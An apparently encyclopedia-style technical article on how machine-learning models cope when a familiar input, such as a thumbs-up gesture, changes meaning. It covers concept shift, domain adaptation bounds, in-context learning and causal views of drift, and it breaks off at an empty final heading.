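# Out-of-distribution generalisation when familiar inputs change their meaning

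## How a change of meaning differs from an unusual input

Out-of-distribution generalisation is a machine-learning model's ability to give right answers on data that differ from its training data. The data can differ because an input looks unusual or because a familiar input has a different meaning. Suppose a vision-language model (VLM), which accepts images and text and answers in text, was trained on many photographs of a thumbs-up, nearly all from settings where the gesture means approval. A photograph of a thumbs-up in thick fog is unusual, and the model may fail to make out the hand, but the right answer is still "approval". A sharp, well-lit photograph from a place where the gesture is an insult looks like the training photographs, so the model recognises the hand easily and answers "approval", which is wrong.

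The two failures need different fixes. Adding more foggy photographs to the training data would help with the first, but adding more photographs from the old settings would either do nothing for the second or reinforce the mistake. Researchers nonetheless call both "distribution shift", a term for any difference between a model's training data and the data it is used on.

### Three shifts in numbers

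Some notation helps distinguish the cases. X is the input, here a photograph, and Y is the right answer. P(X) is how often each input appears, such as the share of photographs that show a thumbs-up. P(Y|X), read as "the probability of Y given X", is how often each answer is right for a given input, such as the share of thumbs-ups that mean approval.

In many applications, the same input can have different correct labels on different occasions. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (Webb, Hyde and colleagues, 2015) therefore rejects an older definition of a concept as a function from inputs to labels, which allows only one label for each input. It instead defines a concept as the joint distribution P(X,Y), which records how often each pairing of input and label occurs.

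*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard definitions of the three usual types of shift. Under covariate shift, P(X) changes but P(Y|X) does not. Under label shift, the overall share of each answer, P(Y), changes, but the mix of inputs that goes with each answer, P(X|Y), does not. Under concept shift, P(Y|X) changes.

In a hypothetical example, a model sorts photographs of two gestures, a thumbs-up and an open palm, into friendly and hostile. Half of the training photographs show a thumbs-up and half show a palm. Of these, 90% of the thumbs-ups and 60% of the palms are friendly.

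| | Thumbs-ups among all photographs: P(X) | Friendly among all photographs: P(Y) | Friendly among thumbs-ups: P(Y given X) | Thumbs-ups among friendly photographs: P(X given Y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 50% | 75% | 90% | 60% |
| Covariate shift | 20% | 66% | 90% | 27% |
| Label shift | 30% | 25% | 50% | 60% |
| Concept shift | 50% | 35% | 10% | 14% |

In the covariate row, thumbs-ups are rarer than before, but each one is just as likely to be friendly. Similarly, when fog becomes common, the input "thumbs-up in fog" goes from almost never appearing to appearing often, but its correct answer stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) lists more rain or fog than the designers anticipated among the causes of covariate shift, along with blurred cameras and cars built for American roads being used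 on British ones.

The label row describes a tenser place, where friendly gestures of every kind are rarer. Friendly people there still choose the thumb 60% of the time and hostile people 20%, as in training. In the concept row, each gesture is as common as it was in training, but the thumb is now an insult.

A change in P(Y|X) does not prove that a meaning has changed. In the label row, the share of thumbs-ups that are friendly fell from 90% to 50%, so P(Y|X) changed, but nobody changed what a thumbs-up means. Hostility became more common, which lowered the probability that any ambiguous gesture was friendly. Webb and colleagues warn that these quantities are interdependent; for example, P(Y) cannot change unless P(X) or P(Y|X) does. In their example, a firm makes two products in equal numbers, and 10% of each are defective. The firm then halves the first product's defect rate. The production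 mix stays the same, but the first product's share of defective goods drops from a half to a third, so P(X|Y) changes as a side effect.

They propose the term "pure class drift" for cases where P(Y|X) changes but P(X) does not. The concept row of the table fits this description. So does the clear thumbs-up abroad, provided that people there make and photograph the gesture about as often as people at home. A model cannot detect pure class drift from the inputs alone, because their distribution has not changed.

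They also distinguish the scope of a change, meaning the portion of possible inputs for which P(Y|X) changes. A programmer who swaps the names of two functions changes the right answer for a tiny portion of the text a language model might read, but changes it completely for that portion. The model's accuracy averaged over ordinary text would hardly change.

Concept shift also includes cases where no meaning changes. Yang, Han and colleagues introduce distribution shift with the question of which team Messi plays for. A model with training data from before 2023 may favour Paris Saint-Germain, although the correct answer has since become Inter Miami. P(Y|X) has changed because the same question has a new answer, but "Messi" and "plays for" mean what they did before. An example from Webb and colleagues is less clear. When tax law changes, so does the set of attributes that make a taxpayer compliant.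 One could say either that "compliant" has a new meaning or that the law has new content, and the choice probably matters little. In clearer cases, a model with an outdated fact needs the current fact in its place, while a model that meets a familiar word in a new sense usually has to keep the old sense too and work out which one applies.

### Two uses of "semantic shift"

Much of the literature uses "semantic shift" for something other than a change in meaning, such as the thumbs-up that has become an insult, even though the word "semantic" suggests that use.

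Researchers who build detectors for unfamiliar inputs use the term "semantic shift" for unseen classes. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) divides distribution shift into covariate shift and semantic shift, and counts a test image as semantic shift when it belongs to a class that was absent from training. P(Y) changes because the set of possible classes has grown. For example, if a user uploads a selfie to a food classifier, the classifier has no correct label for it and should reject the picture or pass it to a person. *Out-of-Distribution Data* (2024), a later survey of the field, uses the term in the same way.

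Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, define semantic shift differently, as a difference in P(Y|X) between training and test data, whether or not P(X) also changes. The insulting thumbs-up clearly fits that definition. Their own example, however, is a fox shown to a classifier that has learned only dogs and cats, and their abstract attributes the shift to the emergence of new classes. This example does not fit the definition very well, because the correct label for a fox has not changed and the classifier merely lacks it.

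The two uses of "semantic shift" differ most in what a model should do. It should decline to answer when shown the unfamiliar fox, but it should still answer when shown the thumbs-up, with a different answer from before. A detector of unfamiliar inputs could catch every fox and still miss every insulting thumbs-up, because the picture itself is familiar. A report that a method "handles semantic shift" is therefore uninformative about changed meanings unless the reader knows which definition it uses.

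Other terms are also ambiguous, so the symbols are safer than the names. Hodge and colleagues use "semantic shift" for both phenomena: a label shift, in which a new class appears, and a concept shift, in which the definition of a label changes. *Exploring Covariate and Concept Shift for Out-of-Distribution Detection and Calibration* instead applies "concept shift" to the step from a dog to a cat, which is a change in what the picture shows. Yang, Han and colleagues treat "concept drift" as a synonym of concept shift, but Webb and colleagues use it for any change in the joint distribution, including fog.

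The broadest term, "out-of-distribution", has drawn the same complaint. In *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not*, Farquhar and Gal (2022) object that researchers use it ambiguously, so people may believe they have made progress on out-of-distribution data in general when the progress holds only in limited cases. They criticise a standard definition, which counts data as out-of-distribution if they come from a different distribution than the training data. That definition is too loose because the foggy thumb, the fox and the insult all satisfy it, even though a method that copes with one of them may be useless for the others.

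Farquhar and Gal distinguish four types of out-of-distribution data: transformed, related, complement and synthetic distributions. They sort existing datasets and techniques among these types and supply a template for stating what range of shift a paper considers. Fogged photographs fit naturally among the transformed distributions, and unseen classes among the complement distributions. But none of the four types is specific to the case where the input is ordinary and its right answer has changed, so one still has to check separately whether P(Y|X) has changed.

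*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, reaches a similar view from the mathematical side. It treats out-of-distribution generalisation as several problems, and what one can prove depends on how the new environments relate to those the learner has observed. Something has to carry over, whether a conditional probability such as P(Y|X), a representation or a mechanism. Fog leaves P(Y|X) unchanged, but P(Y|X) changes when a thumbs-up becomes an insult, so the learner needs some other source of information about the new answer.

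### Kinds of new meaning, and how a model finds out

In some cases of new meaning, a person gives a familiar word, symbol or image a meaning that contradicts its usual one. For example, a programmer might swap two function names, an exercise might set π equal to 5, or a chart's legend might use red for profit. These are reassigned meanings. The learned meaning is the one the model acquired in training and uses by default. It remains available after someone announces a new meaning, and the two compete. If the model still answers by the new meaning, that is an override.

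In other cases the sign has had several meanings all along, and nobody has reassigned it. *Mind the Gesture* (Yerukola, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of crossed fingers, a wish for good luck in the United States and an offensive gesture in parts of Vietnam, especially towards women. A context variable determines which meaning applies. Here it is roughly the country, though the audience evidently matters too. The variable can be visible, as when a caption names the place, or hidden, as when someone has cropped the photograph down to the hand. A model may well have seen both meanings in training, in very unequal proportions. It then has to choose between two meanings it has learned, which is not quite the same as overriding one, although it may still default to the more frequent meaning.

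Then there are newly created meanings. An experimenter invents a nonce word such as "dax" and applies it to some kitchen tool, or draws a fresh symbol and assigns it an arithmetical operation. These cases fit the definitions awkwardly. If an input never occurred in training, the training data supply no P(Y|X) for it, so there is nothing from which the new P(Y|X) could differ, and "concept shift" is strictly the wrong name. They belong in the discussion anyway, because they make a good comparison. Suppose that a model picks up "dax" at once but stumbles when "fork" receives the very same new meaning. Its difficulty then probably lies in setting the old meaning aside, since it has shown that it can take up a new one. (An invented word is never perfectly blank, of course; its spelling may resemble that of real words.)

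How the model learns of the change also matters. The most direct way is a stated rule, such as "in this task, a thumbs-up is an insult". Or the model may get only examples, such as several thumbs-ups labelled "hostile", and have to infer the rule. Or it may get only surrounding cues, such as the language on a shop sign or the faces of onlookers. With cues, the model must first notice that the usual reading is in doubt, a step that a stated rule makes unnecessary.

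Sometimes the input contains no sign of its new meaning. If the photograph is cropped to the hand and has no caption, a person could not tell approval from insult either, so a wrong answer is weak evidence about the model's abilities. A confident wrong answer is somewhat worse, because the model's answer could have included both meanings or a question about where the picture came from.

These channels combine with all three kinds of meaning. The chart in which red means profit may have a legend, which is a stated rule, or only a few labelled bars, which are examples. A nonce word can come with a definition or appear in a sentence that makes its sense clear. Two experiments on "changed meanings" may disagree because they used different combinations. Failure is more serious when the rule was explicit, because the model then had all the information it needed.

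Rules, examples and cues usually reach a language model through its prompt, the text and images it receives before it answers. In-context learning means picking up a task from the prompt without any change to the model's weights, the numerical settings that training produces. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* describes the version with examples, in which a user puts pairs of inputs and outputs before the test case. A user can also convey the task through instructions.

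A language model uses all the preceding text in the prompt to compute a probability for each possible next piece of text. If three earlier lines pair a thumbs-up with "hostile", they can raise the probability of "hostile" for the fourth thumbs-up. The model's weights don't change, so a new conversation without those lines starts again from the learned meaning. Fine-tuning, which is further training on new examples, does change the weights, so a meaning learned that way can persist across conversations.

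With in-context learning, whether an example counts as a change of meaning or an unusual input depends on what X includes. Suppose a prompt contains a photograph of a thumbs-up and the rule "a thumbs-up is an insult here". If X is the photograph alone, the rule changes P(Y|X), so this is a change of meaning. If X is the whole prompt, including the rule, P(Y|X) stays the same because the correct answer to that prompt has always been the same. The prompt is then an unusual input that the model has never seen before. The narrower definition of X is more useful for most purposes, because the gesture or word has a usual meaning that can change, while the whole prompt does not. But the wider definition is also legitimate, and some would say it removes the distinction altogether.

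## Theory: what a learner can and cannot do when the same input needs a new answer

If X is the photograph alone, a short derivation gives a limit on what any model can achieve. Suppose a model sorts photographs of gestures into friendly and hostile, both at home and abroad. Each photograph is equally common in both places, but those that are friendly at home are hostile abroad, and vice versa. The model's rule, h, depends only on the photograph, so it gives each photograph the same answer in both places.

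For any single photograph, the right answers at home and abroad are opposites, and h gives one of them. It is therefore wrong in exactly one of the two places. Averaging over all the photographs gives

error at home + error abroad = 1.

A rule that mislabels 2% of photographs at home mislabels 98% of them abroad, whereas a coin flip mislabels 50% in both places. A larger model or more training data cannot remove this limit, because the argument does not depend on either. Any extra training that reduces the error at home raises the error abroad by the same amount.

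A change of meaning usually affects only some inputs. If the labels reverse for a share q of the photographs and stay the same for the rest, a classifier's error rates under the old and new labels sum to at least q. On the reversed photographs alone, they sum to 1.

*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives the same result for a setting where the inputs at first differ. Domain adaptation means training on labelled data from one setting, the source, for use in another, the target, where labels are scarce or missing. In the paper's example, the source inputs are numbers spread evenly between −1 and 0, and the target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2. The correct label in both settings is 1 for numbers between −1/2 and 3/2, and 0 otherwise. Many adaptation methods transform the inputs until the two settings look alike,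 in the hope that a rule learned in one will then work in the other. Here, adding 1 to the source inputs and subtracting 1 from the target inputs aligns them perfectly between 0 and 1. But numbers above 1/2 now have the label 1 in the source and 0 in the target, and numbers below 1/2 have the reverse, so the error rates of any rule in the two settings sum to 1. The transformation removed the information that distinguished source inputs from target inputs.

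### The domain adaptation bound

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved the best-known guarantee for this kind of transfer. It covers yes/no classification with rules from some class H, such as all the rules that a given network can represent. Apart from a sampling term that shrinks as the number of unlabelled inputs grows, it states that for every rule h in H

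target error of h ≤ source error of h + ½d + λ.

The source error is how often h is wrong in the setting where it was trained. The divergence d compares the inputs of the two settings. Two rules in H may disagree with each other more often on inputs from one setting than on inputs from the other, and d is twice the largest such difference in frequency across all pairs of rules. λ is the smallest sum of source and target error that any single rule in H achieves.

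The proof compares h with the rule h* that achieves this smallest total. The target error of h is at most the target error of h* plus the rate at which h and h* disagree on target inputs. That rate exceeds their disagreement rate on source inputs by at most ½d, and the source rate is at most the source error of h plus the source error of h*. Since the two errors of h* sum to λ, the target error of h is at most its source error plus ½d plus λ.

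For the reversed gestures, a good model has a source error near 0. The source and target inputs are identical, so d is 0. Every rule's source and target errors sum to 1, so λ is 1. The bound therefore limits the target error to about 1, which is true of any rule.

An engineer can estimate the source error and d without target labels, but not λ. Both estimates can therefore look excellent just before the model fails completely. Ben-David and colleagues state that when λ is large, no one can expect to find a good target rule by training on the source alone. They regard small λ as the relevant case, and their opening example is a spam filter that moves between users who generally agree on what spam is. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes a large λ as a concept-shift failure, in which no shared rule exists, rather than a failure to align the inputs.

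The same text separately proves that no amount of source data can determine the labels of inputs that never occur in the source, because those labels could be anything. The reversed gestures are the opposite case, since every one of those photographs already appears in the source data.

Labels from the target help, but old labels mixed in with them can cancel them out. Ben-David and colleagues also study a learner that minimises a weighted error, with weight α on the target and 1 − α on the source. If the labels are exact opposites, this weighted error equals (1 − α) + (2α − 1) × target error. At α = ½ it is ½ for every rule, so the learner has no basis for choosing between rules. Above ½, it learns the new meaning and unlearns the old one, because a single rule that depends only on X cannot keep both.

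### Adding a context variable

To keep both meanings, the rule needs another input. Let C be a context variable, here the place where someone took the photograph. Then

P(Y|X) = the sum, over every possible context c, of P(Y|X, C = c) × P(C = c|X).

The probability of an answer given the photograph alone is the average of its probabilities in the different places, with each place weighted by how likely the photograph is to have come from there.

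Suppose a gesture means approval in 90% of cases and an insult in the other 10%, and the place fully determines which. The most accurate rule that uses only the gesture always answers "approval". It is wrong in 10% of cases overall but misses every insult. Answering "insult" at random 10% of the time, to match the frequencies, would catch a tenth of the insults but raise the overall error to 18%. If missing an insult were more than nine times as bad as wrongly suspecting one, the best rule that uses only the gesture would always answer "insult" and get every approval wrong. A model could instead output probabilities of 90% for approval and 10% for insult. These would be well calibrated on average, but they would be the same in a place where the gesture is always an insult.

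A rule that receives both the gesture and the place can always be right. The error-sum argument no longer applies, because "this gesture at home" and "this gesture abroad" are now different inputs with one right answer each. Such a rule also stays correct when the mix of places changes, because P(Y|X, C), the probability of each meaning given the gesture and the place, stays the same. If photographs from abroad go from 10% to 90% of the total, the error of a blind rule, which sees only the gesture and gives its home meaning, also rises from 10% to 90%.

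This does not make training data from home sufficient. With the place included in the input, λ can fall to 0, but home and abroad now have no inputs in common, so d can reach its maximum of 2 and the bound is as empty as before. The learner has to meet both places, or else places similar enough that it can work out what a new one implies. (Whether a suitable C exists for every change of meaning is disputed.)

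Cues to the context are also imperfect. Suppose a shop sign indicates the right place in 85% of photographs from either place. By Bayes' rule, a sign that indicates a place abroad raises the probability of an insult from 10% to 39%, so "approval" is still the better answer. If the sign is right 95% of the time, the probability rises to 68% and "insult" becomes the better answer. The cue's reliability has to exceed the frequency of the more common meaning, which is 90% here. A model that ignores a weak cue to a rare meaning may therefore be giving the best answer for the information it has.

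### When other inputs from the same place help

The context can also consist of other inputs from the same environment, such as one person's handwriting. *Context is Environment* (Gupta, Jegelka and colleagues, 2023) introduced a training method based on this, called in-context risk minimization (ICRM). Each training step picks an environment at random and draws a sequence of examples from it. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, predicts each label from the current input and the inputs before it, but never sees the earlier labels. At test time, inputs from a new environment arrive one by one, and each is added to the context.

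With no context, the ideal ICRM predictor is the same as one from ordinary training on the pooled data, which estimates P(Y|X). The main theorem is that, as the context grows, the predictor's average uncertainty about the label converges to that of a predictor that knows the environment E, provided some function of the context converges to the relevant features of that environment. This uncertainty is lower than under ordinary training whenever I(Y; E|X) > 0, meaning the environment carries information about the label that the input lacks. For the gesture with the 90/10 split, that information is 0.47 bits per photograph.

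Gupta and colleagues tested the method on four image datasets. The table gives average percentage accuracy in unseen environments. For the last column, the training sequences mixed inputs from all environments, so the context could no longer identify any one environment.

| Unseen environment | Ordinary training | ICRM, no context | ICRM, 25 inputs | ICRM, 100 inputs | Mixed sequences, 100 inputs |
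|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New writers (FEMNIST) | 79.3 | 78.7 | 87.2 | 87.8 | 80.9 |
| New rotations of digits (Rotated MNIST) | 94.2 | 93.6 | 96.1 | 96.2 | 92.7 |
| Tumour images from a new hospital (Camelyon17) | 68.6 | 92.0 | 90.7 | 90.8 | 90.7 |
| New image corruptions (Tiny ImageNet-C) | 31.8 | 38.3 | 39.2 | 39.2 | 39.3 |

The handwriting result bears most on changed meanings. A short vertical stroke may be a one from one writer and a letter l from another, and the writer's other characters help to show which it is. Accuracy for the writers with the worst results also rose, from 59.8% without context to 70.6% with 100 inputs as context. Most of the gain disappeared when the training sequences mixed writers. The hospital result is weaker evidence, though it looks more impressive, because the improvement appears even without context and mixing the environments makes no difference. Gupta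 and colleagues attribute that improvement to better image features.

For new environments, they prove a guarantee only under a specific model of the data. They describe each environment by the distribution of inputs for each label. The guarantee covers test environments whose description is closer to some training environment than to any label-swapped copy of one. An environment with the labels exactly reversed is such a copy, so the guarantee doesn't cover it. No such guarantee could, because unlabelled inputs look the same whichever way round the labels are.

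Müller, Kühmichel and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Context-Aware Domain Generalization*, worked out more generally when a set of unlabelled inputs can improve predictions. Two conditions are necessary:

- The set must reveal something about the environment that the single input does not.
- The environment must reveal something about the answer that the single input does not.

Together the two conditions are sufficient if the set identifies the environment exactly, but not in general. Covariate shift of any kind, including fog, fails the condition about answers because P(Y|X) is the same in every environment. The clear thumbs-up abroad fails the condition about environments if photographs from abroad look just like those from home. A thousand more photographs would not help then, though a single caption might.

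Both conditions can be tested by training ordinary models with and without the extra information, and Müller and colleagues found real datasets that fail each one. In PACS, which contains pictures in several artistic styles, one picture is nearly always enough to identify the style, so a set adds nothing. In OfficeHome, which shows everyday objects, a set helps identify the environment, but the classifier's answers don't improve even when it is given the environment directly.

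Their experiment with coloured digits comes closer to a reversal of meaning. The task is to say whether a digit is below five. The background colour agrees with the label 80% or 90% of the time in training, but only 10% of the time in the test environment. A model that relied on colour scored 84.6% in the familiar environments and 10.2% in the new one, while a model restricted to shape scored about 73% in both. The team then used a set of inputs to detect an unfamiliar environment and switch from the colour model to the shape model, which gave 84.1% in the familiar environments and 73.1% in the new one. The same switch based on single images scored only 14.0% in the new environment. Both colours occur with both groups of digits in training, so the change is visible only in how colours and shapes are paired across a set of images. The method detects that colour has become unreliable but doesn't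 learn its new meaning, which would allow colour to predict the label correctly 90% of the time.

### In-context learning as inference about the task

Labelled examples in a prompt supply what unlabelled inputs lack. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, proposed an account of how a language model could use them. Imagine that each training document comes about in two steps: nature draws a hidden concept, such as "short biography", and the concept then governs which words follow which. To predict the next word well, a model has to infer the concept from the text so far. A prompt full of examples exploits the same skill. The model's prediction is

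P(output|prompt) = the sum, over every concept, of P(output|concept, prompt) × P(concept|prompt).

This is the context-variable formula again, with the concept as C and the prompt as the evidence about it. Xie and colleagues prove that, as the number of examples grows, the most probable output becomes the correct one for the prompt's concept. The theorem assumes that each example carries enough information to outweigh the prompt's unusual format, since ordinary documents rarely string unrelated examples together. It also assumes that the prompt's concept is among those that generated the training data.

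The account was tested on small networks trained on about 10 million tokens of artificial text from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of examples in the prompt. When the training data came from only one concept, extra examples did not improve accuracy, and prompts built from concepts outside the original five also failed. Larger transformers did better even at equal training loss, with 81% accuracy for 12 layers and 85% for 16.

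A small calculation shows what the account implies for a reassigned meaning. Suppose a model starts with odds of 99 to 1 that a thumbs-up has its old meaning, and the prompt then labels one thumbs-up after another "hostile". Let each such example be 9 times likelier under the new meaning than under the old. That would be the case if labels matched the current meaning 90% of the time, for instance. Each example multiplies the odds of the new meaning by 9, so after n examples

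P(new meaning) = 9ⁿ / (9ⁿ + 99).

| Contrary examples | P(new), prior odds 99 to 1 | P(new), prior odds 9,999 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 0.99 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.86 |

With starting odds of 99 to 1 in favour of the old meaning, the new meaning is still slightly less likely after two examples but much more likely after three. The third example changes the preferred answer, although it carries the same weight as the others. Making the starting odds a hundred times higher delays the switch by only two examples. One stray "friendly" label would cancel one "hostile" label. A stated rule can be treated as a single piece of evidence, which changes the preferred answer on its own only if it is more than 99 times as likely under the new meaning as under the old.

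If the prior probability of the new meaning is exactly zero, no number of examples is enough. This is the formal counterpart of the failure on unseen concepts, but much depends on what counts as a concept. A model's training data may never redefine a thumbs-up as an insult, yet include many texts in which writers redefine their terms. If the prior includes the concept "the text defines its own labels", it need not include the particular redefinition. Xie and colleagues raise the related possibility that a model could handle some unseen concepts by recombining familiar parts.

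### What the calculation leaves out

The constant factor of 9 is unrealistic, because similar examples partly repeat each other. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) models evidence that grows more slowly than the number of examples, and finds that behaviour follows an S-shaped curve with a sudden switch. *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) gives a formula for the switching point when evidence grows this way. If it grows only with the square root of the number of examples, the 99-to-1 switch comes at the fifth example instead of the third. *Stories in Space* (2026) reports that the rate at which evidence accumulates also varies enormously with the particular text. The number of examples real models need therefore has to be measured by experiment.

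The calculation also fixes the prior in advance, but a reader who has met three redefined words in a document would find a fourth less surprising. *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* (2026) studies models that receive several related tasks before the target task and can infer the prior from them.

A more basic objection is that language models may not be doing Bayesian inference. The order of the examples is irrelevant in the calculation, but in the artificial-text experiments of Xie and colleagues, reordering the same four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) devised a stricter test in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* Suppose a model has seen 50 patients in a drug trial and predicts the outcome for another. If it first invents more patients and adds them to its prompt, its prediction should stay the same on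 average, because invented patients contain no new information. This is the martingale property, which any Bayesian learner must satisfy if it treats the order of the data as irrelevant. In three experiments with synthetic data, Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 violated it in some settings, mostly because their predictions drifted as the invented sequences grew longer. Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

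Their result is evidence against reading the worked probabilities as a literal description of those models, which are now several generations old. It is weaker evidence against the account of Xie and colleagues, in which the model infers concepts behind ordinary text. Order matters in ordinary text, so a model could be perfectly Bayesian about text and still fail a test that assumes order is irrelevant. The test also does not rule out the rough pattern in which a strong prior gives way as examples accumulate.

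Finally, the calculation assumes that a model that infers the new meaning will also use it. A model could assign 99% probability to "thumbs-up means insult" and still revert to the old meaning halfway through a long answer, or fail to update a conclusion that depends on the meaning.

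## Theory: is every distribution shift part of one fixed process?

A thumbs-up can mean approval at home and an insult abroad, but a single rule can cover both if the input includes the place. Every distribution shift might be explained in the same way. Under this thesis, training and test data come from one fixed data-generating process, a probabilistic source that may contain hidden variables, and an apparent shift is a change in some variable that the learner did not see.

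In symbols, there is a single joint distribution P(C, X, Y) over contexts, inputs and answers. The training data come from some contexts and the test data from others, so P(Y|X) can differ between them while P(Y|X, C) stays the same. This could mean that a model could work out which context it is in and apply what it learned in other contexts. It could also mean only that someone could always write such a distribution down, which is much easier to defend.

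The simplest choice for C is the date. *A probability theoretic approach to drifting data in continuous time domains* (2019) treats the time of each observation as a random variable alongside the data. A later survey, *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023), states the main theorem of this approach, which is that there is no drift if and only if data and time are statistically independent. *Causal Explanation of Concept Drift* (2025) uses the same definition to explain what changed in a given case.

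Suppose half the thumbs-up photographs in a collection were taken before the gesture changed meaning and half after, and that 90% of the earlier ones are friendly but only 10% of the later ones. This is usually described as a change in P(Y|X), but the joint distribution of date and data stays fixed. The date provides 0.53 bits of information about whether each gesture is friendly, much as a caption might. Detecting drift then means testing whether data and dates are independent, a standard statistical problem.

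However, that test needs data from both periods. A model trained before the change was trained on only one half of the joint distribution, which does not determine the other. The survey also notes that a different distribution might hold so briefly that nobody ever samples it, in which case the drift is an artefact of the formal model. *A Remark on Concept Drift for Dependent Data* (2023) discusses the difficulty of defining drift when observations depend on one another. For instance, if speakers copy the people they heard last, a long run of insulting thumbs-ups could come from a copying habit that never changed.

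### Hidden contexts

The idea that a hidden variable can cause a concept to change is about thirty years old in machine learning. In *Learning in the Presence of Concept Drift and Hidden Contexts*, Widmer and Kubat (1996) studied learners that receive examples one at a time, in domains where the right concept depends on something outside the input. They explain that when this hidden context shifts, the target concept can change with it, which appears as concept drift.

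Their algorithms keep only a window of recent examples that they currently treat as reliable. They also store descriptions of earlier concepts and reuse them when an old context returns, and a heuristic that monitors the system's behaviour controls both functions. If a service's photographs come from home, then from abroad, then from home again, a learner that only forgets has to learn the home meaning twice, but one with stored concepts can reuse it. *Tracking Context Changes Through Meta-Learning* (Widmer, 1997) described systems that learn to detect contexts during ordinary operation, and reported substantial gains in accuracy over simpler learners when contexts changed.

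Hidden contexts are often mundane. *A Framework for Generating Data to Simulate Changing Environments* gives the examples of illumination in image recognition and accents in speech recognition. The same vowel can belong to different words in different accents, so how it should be heard depends on the accent. In their review of the field, *Learning under Concept Drift*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2020) more cautiously say that hidden variables, which nobody can measure directly, might cause drift.

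*Understanding Continual Learning Settings with Data Distribution Drift Analysis* (Lesort, Caccia and Rish, 2021) turned the idea into a general model of continual learning, where a system must learn from a changing stream of data without forgetting what it learned before. A hidden random process produces a context C at each moment. Given the context, the examples are independent draws from one distribution, so the distribution changes only when C does. In one example, a recommendation system, the user's mood is the context and the user's preferences are the labels.

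A learner's accuracy depends heavily on how quickly contexts change. Lesort and colleagues write α for the probability that the context stays the same from one step to the next. If α is 0.99, a context lasts 100 examples on average, so a learner that needs three contrary examples to abandon an old meaning would be right most of the time. If α is 0.5, a context lasts two examples on average, and it would usually change again before the same learner had abandoned the old meaning.

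The model also allows for both closed and open-ended worlds. A closed world has a finite set of contexts, so a learner can eventually meet them all, as a robot can explore every room of a building. Reusing a stored concept works there, but in an open-ended world new contexts can keep arriving forever, and the next one may not match any stored concept.

### Changed backgrounds and changed mechanisms

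P(Y|X) can change for quite different reasons. Barboza, Barddal and colleagues (2026) propose a taxonomy of these reasons in *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective*. They use a structural causal model, in which a function, called a mechanism, computes each variable from its direct causes and some independent noise. Drift occurs when the distribution of the background variables changes or when a mechanism changes.

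The table applies their five types to gestures. In this example, the answer is how onlookers interpret a gesture, and its direct causes are the gesture and the place.

| Type of drift | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exogenous | How often a background variable takes each value | A fashion makes thumbs-ups rarer everywhere |
| Endogenous | The mechanism behind a variable inside the model | Tourists start to copy local gestures, so place affects the choice of gesture differently |
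| Target | The mechanism behind the answer | Onlookers start to take a thumbs-up as an insult |
| Confounder | How often a common cause of input and answer takes each value | More photographs come from abroad, where people both choose and read gestures differently |
| Structural | Which variables affect which | The age of the person gesturing starts to matter |

Barboza and colleagues match exogenous drift to covariate shift and the other four types of drift to a changed P(Y|X). Confounder drift is the interesting case for the fixed-process thesis because P(Y|X) changes although every mechanism stays the same. Their example is a treatment that doctors give more often to severely ill patients. Suppose 80% of severe cases and 20% of mild ones receive it, and it raises the recovery rate from 30% to 40% in severe cases and from 80% to 90% in mild ones.

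If half of all patients are severe cases, 50% of treated patients recover and 70% of untreated ones do. If the share of severe cases falls to 10%, recovery rises to 75% among the treated and 79% among the untreated. In both periods, the treatment raises the recovery rate by ten percentage points at each level of severity. Someone who doesn't know how severe the cases are would think the treatment was harmful and then became much less so. Barboza and colleagues point out that when a confounder such as severity is unrecorded, observational data alone cannot establish that the causal effect stayed the same.

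A defender of the thesis could answer the apparent counterexample of target drift, where the mechanism itself changes, by adding a variable S for the convention in force. One larger mechanism would then compute the answer from the gesture, the place and S, and the changed mechanism would become a changed background variable. Whether a shift counts as a change in the mechanism or in a variable therefore depends partly on which variables the modeller included. This redescription does not help a learner that has seen only the old convention, because its data contain no information about what the larger mechanism does under the new one.

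The right remedy also depends on what caused the shift. Barboza and colleagues simulated streams of 20,000 examples with a drift every 2,000. Exogenous drift usually left accuracy stable in two of their three causal graphs, while endogenous drift typically caused a drop and then a recovery as the classifier learned from new examples. Adding a detector that triggers when errors rise had mixed effects, and with more complex mechanisms it sometimes lowered accuracy further. They suggest that discarding old knowledge helps when the new rule contradicts the old one, but wastes useful training when the data have only moved into a region the learner had not seen. This is a hypothesis, but it fits the distinction between an input whose meaning has changed and one that is merely unusual.

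### Predictable change

Some researchers define drift to exclude regular changes, which they treat as part of the fixed process. In *Learning from Data Streams*, Read and Žliobaitė (2022) define concept drift as a change that nobody could foresee, so they count the temperature's rise every summer and fall every winter as part of the concept. Under this definition, if a sign meant one thing on weekdays and another at weekends, a learner that knew the day of the week would find no drift.

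On this definition, whether something is drift depends on how much of the pattern a learner has seen. As Read recorded more temperatures inside and outside a building near Paris, the mean, variance and trend of the series all looked different. A learner would find steady warming in a few weeks of spring data, but a cycle in several years of data. Read and Žliobaitė add that a trend that looks predictable will probably break in the long run. Since nobody can observe the true distribution behind real data, any claim that a trend is or is not drift remains a hypothesis.

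They also describe drift as a secondary generating process, a further distribution from which the distribution in force at each moment is drawn. This is slightly at odds with calling drift unforeseeable. If the further distribution is fixed and known, the change is unforeseeable only in the way a coin toss is, since we know the odds of each outcome. The fixed-process thesis includes this second level in the source.

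### Solomonoff induction

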